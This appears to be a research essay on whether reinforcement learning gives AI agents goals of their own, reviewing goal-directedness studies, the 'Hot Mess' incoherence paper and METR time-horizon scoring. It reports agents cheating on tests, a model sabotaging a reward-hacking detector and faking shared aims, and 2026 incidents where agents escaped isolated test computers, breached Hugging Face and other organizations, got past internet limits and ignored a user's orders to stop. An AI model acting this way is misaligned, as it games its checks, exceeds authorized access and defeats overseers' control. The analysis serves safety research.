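Suppose a base model recovers from an error in 1 attempt out of 100, and the RL-trained version does so in 70. Only the trained model reliably gets past obstacles, yet by Yue and colleagues' measure RL has added nothing, because the base model could already recover. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to check a result, abandon an approach or set a smaller goal. Knowing this is a large part of pursuing a goal, so their conclusion also suggests that RL makes a model a better agent.

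The studies offer some reassurance about the kind of agent RL produces. If RL mostly selects among patterns from human writing, people should recognize a trained model's methods. Yue and colleagues checked two hard problems and found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions. But human writing also includes plenty of cheating, and RL can select that as easily as careful work.

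### Bounded attempts and goals from the prompt

A better defence of the tool view is that RL on varied tasks favours models that pursue whatever goal the prompt gives them and drop it when the attempt ends, so their persistence serves the user. Nothing that happens after an attempt ends can affect its reward. The prompt also changes every time, so the model may have to repair a calendar in one attempt and fill in a spreadsheet in the next. A model with a fixed aim of its own would gain nothing from it in training and might waste effort on it.

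This plausibly describes what developers hope to get, but training rewards passing the checks, whatever the task. A model that aims to pass the checks scores as well as one that aims to satisfy the user when the two goals agree, and better when they differ. Which aim the calendar model learns depends on how often its training includes tasks where it can pass without doing the job.

The limit on attempts also becomes a weaker defence as attempts get longer. At the reading speed LeCun assumed, a person would need about five hours to read 120,000 tokens. In an attempt that long, a model can gain access, leave files behind and encounter people who want to stop it. The defence therefore works better against plans that span many conversations than against misbehaviour within a single long job.

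### Whether the findings hold in 2026

The three studies tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems answered in a single response. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. They also suggested that this might require interaction with an environment over many turns, which agentic RL adds.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that RL can extend a model beyond its base when training follows a curriculum, in which the developer controls which tasks the model meets and when. This fits how GRPO learns, since a group of attempts teaches the model something only if some succeed and some fail. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends Karan and Du's approach by concentrating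 on the points where the model is most uncertain.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from November, finds that some larger base models can also solve hard problems without examples to follow, though their successes may be rare. One is the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters. This supports Yue and colleagues' findings about base models' ability at a larger scale, but the report does not compare the same models after heavy agentic RL.

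Comparisons between a base model and its RL-trained version are also becoming harder to interpret. In 2023, a base model had learned mostly from people. More recently, Xiaomi trained its model on records of agents at work before RL began, and Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained even the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on the output of reasoning models. If a base model has imitated systems trained with RL, some of its abilities came from RL in another model. A study could then find that RL adds little while underestimating how much RL has shaped the system overall.

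Xiaomi's model gained about 14 points on DeepSWE during RL. RL may have made its existing skills more reliable, or it may have taught the model to pass the tests by any available means. The average score would rise in either case, so the gain doesn't show which happened.

### Telling the two readings apart

The readings make different predictions about how a model succeeds. A developer could test them by running a model thousands of times on the same programming tasks before and after agentic RL, and sorting its successes into real repairs and tricks. If RL only makes the model's usual successes more frequent, tricks should make up about the same share of successes afterwards, or a smaller share if they were rare to begin with. If tricks rose from 5 percent of successes to 30 percent, the training would have selected for them. Repeating the test at several stages of training would measure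 Byrnes's exchange rate.

In another experiment, the user would tell the model that one of the tests is wrong and that it should follow the written specification, even though the program will then fail that test. A model that takes its goal from the prompt should comply, while one that has learned to pursue passing tests should look for reasons to pass anyway, and do so more often the more RL it has had. The prompts would have to differ from those in training, because otherwise a model might comply only because it had learned the right response to this kind of conflict.

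Researchers could also test Soares's view that wanting comes with competence at long tasks against Christiano's suspicion that it comes from selection on reward. They could compare two models with the same score on long tasks, one trained by RL and the other on records of skilled people's work, to see whether the RL-trained model resists interruption more. The records would have to come from people, because a model trained to imitate RL-trained agents might pick up their habits. Producing enough records would be expensive, and usually only the developers have copies of a leading model from before and after RL.

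## What tests and incidents show about goals in trained agents

Most public evidence about the goals of trained agents comes from their behavior. Researchers have run controlled tests on finished models, mostly from 2025. In 2026, developers testing or training several far more capable agents also saw them do things nobody had asked for.

### Whether models use all their ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. MEG cannot tell these apart, since a short-sighted mouse that tries hard to find the cheese may score no higher than a sharp-eyed mouse that dawdles. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by estimating what a model could achieve at full effort:

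$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result at full effort}-\text{random result}}$$

A score of 1 means the model uses all its ability, however limited, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tests take place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one of them, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. With four blocks to choose from, two random ones have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17. A model that can measure perfectly but builds towers averaging 16.5 centimetres scores

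$$\frac{16.5-15}{17-15}=0.75$$

If the model instead measured poorly even when measuring was its only job, full effort would get it to only 16.6 centimetres, and the same towers would earn it a score of 0.94.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some tasks were harder, such as building two towers of nearly equal height while one action in five went wrong at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, and most models fell clearly short of theirs on some tasks. The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

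Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when a tower collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. So the score seems to measure a fairly stable trait.

These results give the agency-level claim some support, because the models of early 2025 did not try very hard to achieve the goals they were given. But a model that puts little effort into a given goal may be pursuing a different one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. They tested only the goal in the prompt, and they left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.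 The results are therefore a poor guide to models trained heavily with agentic RL. Taking too few measurements would reduce reward in such training, so later models should score higher if it works as expected.

### Looking inside an agent

Arghal and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through grid mazes of up to 15 by 15. The prompt showed the whole maze and named the goal square. The agent chose worse moves in bigger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the goal's location and not to incidental features of the layout.

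Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67 percent of the time. The prompt contained no instruction to do this. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, pretraining gave the model a slight attraction to an object regardless of the user's goal, which counts against the idea that imitation gives a model behaviour but no drives.

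They also asked whether the agent's wrong moves meant that it had no goal. They trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the agent's internal signals. It got about 70 percent of the squares right and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one, as would be expected if the agent were pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map of the maze.

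The 58 percent figure needs some caution because the share was 88 percent in fairly open grids and only 37 percent in the densest mazes. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of fitting a slightly different map by luck. Arghal and colleagues found that altering the signals changed the agent's moves only when they did so in every layer of the network at once, and they say they have not established that the internal map causes the moves. The study still gives a reason not to conclude that an agent has no goal because it performs badly, at least for one small model in a toy world.

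### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how more capable systems will fail. They might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or they might behave inconsistently and serve no goal at all. To tell which, the researchers give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

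Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next.

Suppose two agents each write a program that has to pass four tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. Both agents fail one test per attempt, but agent A always fails the fourth test, while agent B fails a random one each time.

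| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result on the four tests | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 on each |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias squared | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 75% |

The agents fail equally often, but only agent A's failures seem to come from a stable goal that differs from the user's.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. Within a single question, variance also accounted for a larger share of the error in attempts that ran longer than the median than in shorter ones, though both groups were about equally accurate.

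Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest ones. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to move toward it reliably.

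In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it was not trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. If they are right, this gives the agency-level claim some support, since errors that differ every time are unlikely to form a plan.

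### Objections and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by the blogger RobertM, argues that the study defines incoherence in a technical way but draws conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. Under the study's definition, a model that made a random error once in a thousand attempts would count as almost totally incoherent, though it might be more competent than any person, and a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

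One of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply about superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers now call the quantity error-incoherence. They still argue that when a model with this profile departs from its intended goal, it will do so in different ways in different copies and at different times, so its bad behaviour is less likely to build toward any one outcome.

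RobertM also thought the study overstated the effect of size, because in most of the experiments without toy models, larger models were either more coherent than smaller ones or about as coherent. The researchers replied that two of their three kinds of evidence pointed the other way, though one of those was a survey in which people ranked animals, machines and organizations by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. The blog post now describes the relationship between size and coherence as inconsistent, which seems fair.

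The finding about length is more robust, but readers offered mundane explanations for it. Harder tasks cause more mistakes of every kind, and there is no particular reason for difficulty to make a wrong goal show up more often, so the share of random error would rise automatically. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but a long chain of reasoning may still make more of the available answers seem plausible than a short one does. The extra variance would then come from the questions and would be little evidence about the model.

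Other objections concern goals that the measure would miss. A poker player has to vary their play to win, and a burglar who enters by the window one night and the back door the next has the same goal both times. Whether such behaviour counts as incoherent depends on which outcome the researchers record. A system that hid its goals during testing would be even harder to detect, because its only recorded errors would be unintentional. The researchers replied that such a system is a clear case of bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true once it acts on its hidden goals, but the measurement covers only its behaviour during the test.

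The most important limitation, which Hägele and colleagues point out themselves, is that their results are mainly evidence about mistakes on well-specified tasks. They divide bias into two gaps, one between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and one between what its training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was small in all their tasks, which have known answers or fixed tests. Where the reward is badly chosen, they expect the second gap to make up most of the error as models improve, because the other parts shrink. They recommend paying relatively more attention to reward hacking.

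### When the score and the task come apart

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

To see how scoring can matter so much, suppose a model tries a task ten times, solves it honestly four times, passes by cheating three times and fails three times.

| How to score the three cheating attempts | Success rate |
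|---|---|
| As failures | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Left out | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| As successes | 7 of 10, or 70% |

With the horizon set at a 50 percent success rate, this task falls beyond it under the first rule and within it under the other two. When cheating is common on the longest tasks, the choice of rule can change the horizon a lot. METR does not consider the June figures robust, and it had already said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger numbers are very rough.

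The episode also connects the two critiques, because nobody can say how competent GPT-5.6 Sol is at long tasks without first deciding whether it was doing the tasks or aiming to pass the checks. People usually measure an AI system's competence first and argue about its goals afterwards.

The model may have learned during RL to pursue whatever the checks reward, or it may have used a shortcut because the instructions didn't forbid it, as a person might in a puzzle game. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by forbidding the shortcut and seeing whether the cheating stops.

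In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in tests that had nothing to do with passing checks. It cooperated with imaginary criminals, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program 12 percent of the time.

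Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks. This fits Byrnes's worry that people who rate a model's answers cannot tell whether its kindness will last.

However, selection for results alone does not seem to explain the wider misbehaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the other bad behaviour. A plausible reason is that in human writing, people who cheat when it is forbidden also tend to do other bad things, so RL had selected a dishonest character that the model had already learned to play in pretraining.

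The experiment shows that RL in realistic environments can give a model dispositions that carry over to very different tasks. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked environments where cheating was possible.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

The best-known incident took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large number of agents on computers it believed were isolated. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

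METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the test answers. This conclusion is uncertain because motives are hard to establish even for people, and a model's written reasoning may not match whatever produced its actions.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. Three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of the problem in a simulation, which put no real organization at risk. The Next Web describes them in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched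 off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These rates show a weakness in the incoherence measure when people apply it to danger. Suppose the right result is that the agent never attacks an outside target, and it does so with probability $p$. Then

$$\text{error}=p,\qquad \text{bias}^2=p^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{incoherence}=1-p$$

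By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks were 94 percent incoherent and GPT-6 Astra's were 71 percent, so both agents would count as a hot mess. But a successful attack requires many well-ordered steps in a single run. An agent's behaviour can vary a great deal between runs and still be highly organized within one, and one organized run may be enough to cause harm.

The developers responded by slowing some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused RL intended for deployed models for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. By 25 September, OpenAI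 had said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The pauses mostly covered RL and tool use, which suggests that the developers think the problem lies there. But the pauses are indirect evidence about goals, because a company that distrusted its own containment would have paused whether or not it thought its agents had them.

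### Whether the agents did what people asked

LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaky, badly designed containment and a poor understanding of cybersecurity at many AI companies, and called the incidents entirely preventable. Forlini notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

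The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a similar view of the Anthropic case. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it makes AI harder to control, and that he thinks the agents were only doing what people had set them to do. According to the article, people will stop feeling responsible for what they build if the public comes to see agents as autonomous.

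LeCun is surely right about the containment, but bad containment explains only how the agents could get out, not why they did. A machine that only answered questions would not have used the gap. Who is responsible is also a separate question from whether the agents had goals. If a dog gets through a broken fence and bites someone, the owner is to blame, but nobody concludes that the dog had no goal.

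Others think the agents persisted toward a target that nobody intended. In March, before any of the summer's disclosures, Fortune (2026) argued that rogue AI was no longer hypothetical. It cited an agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, one that kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and one in China that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Three anecdotes in three weeks, from an unknown number of agents at work, are little evidence of how common such behaviour is. But the idea that agents persist toward unintended targets fits METR's account of July better than it fits these anecdotes.

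The readings differ on each of the four kinds of goal:

| Kind of goal | The agents did as people asked | The agents persisted toward an unintended target |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the prompt | The whole explanation | Where it started; the target then moved from the test to its scorer |
| Kept across contexts | None | A learned tendency to pursue the score on any task |
| Wide in scope | None | Not needed, since the target could end with the test |
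| Resistant to correction | None; the containment failed | The containment was one more obstacle |

LeCun's reading is strong on prompted goals, because the agents were assigned to hack and did so. But it also implies more than he might like, because an agent that does what it is asked by finding its way out of a supposedly isolated computer is steering past obstacles, and so has a goal in Soares's sense even if a person supplied it. The word "exactly" is also hard to defend, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or to find out how the scorer worked. Perhaps they investigated the scorer to get a good result on the test, but they would still have been pursuing a prompted goal in a way that their users never intended and would have forbidden.

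The evidence that a goal persists across contexts is suggestive. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks in June, and OpenAI's agents concerned themselves with a scorer in July. These incidents and the Anthropic experiment are what one would expect if RL had taught models to pursue the score wherever they find one. The July numbers are not conclusive, however. If all 1,200 agents had worked separately, 700 joining in would suggest a strong tendency in the model. But the agents were messaging each other, so a few may have drawn in the rest, and the episode may be closer to one observation than to 1,200.

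Trained agents have shown little sign of broad goals. Understanding a scorer is a narrow aim, and nothing METR reported suggests that the agents cared about anything beyond the evaluation. The cryptocurrency case looks more like the pursuit of resources that instrumental convergence predicts, but nobody has explained that agent's behavior, and a fault in its instructions could equally be the cause.

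Resistance to correction is harder to judge. An agent that gets out of an isolated computer defeats a limit people had set, but that is different from acting to stop people from changing or ending its work. The agent that kept deleting emails while its user told it to stop comes closer, though it may have failed to take the new instruction into account. To help separate these behaviors, researchers could give agents two equally easy ways out of their limits, one that leads to information about the scorer and one that leads nowhere useful. Agents that pursue the score should take the first far more often, while agents that are merely careless about limits should take both at similar rates. If the researchers also announced a shutdown partway through, they could see whether any agent acted to prevent it.

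Judged against the four kinds, the July incident is good evidence of goal-directedness within a task, moderate evidence of a learned interest in scores, and poor evidence of the lasting, far-reaching aims that the worst scenarios involve.

At an event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun added that an all-powerful system will not appear suddenly because AI improves gradually in many fields, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

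That is a capability-level argument, and it does not depend on whether agents have goals. The argument he gave Forlini is about whose goals agents pursue, and it would hold for stronger systems only if they also kept doing what people meant. Both arguments can be true, but the more he relies on the limits of current AI, the less his explanation of what happened in July applies to systems without those limits, including those AMI Labs hopes to build.
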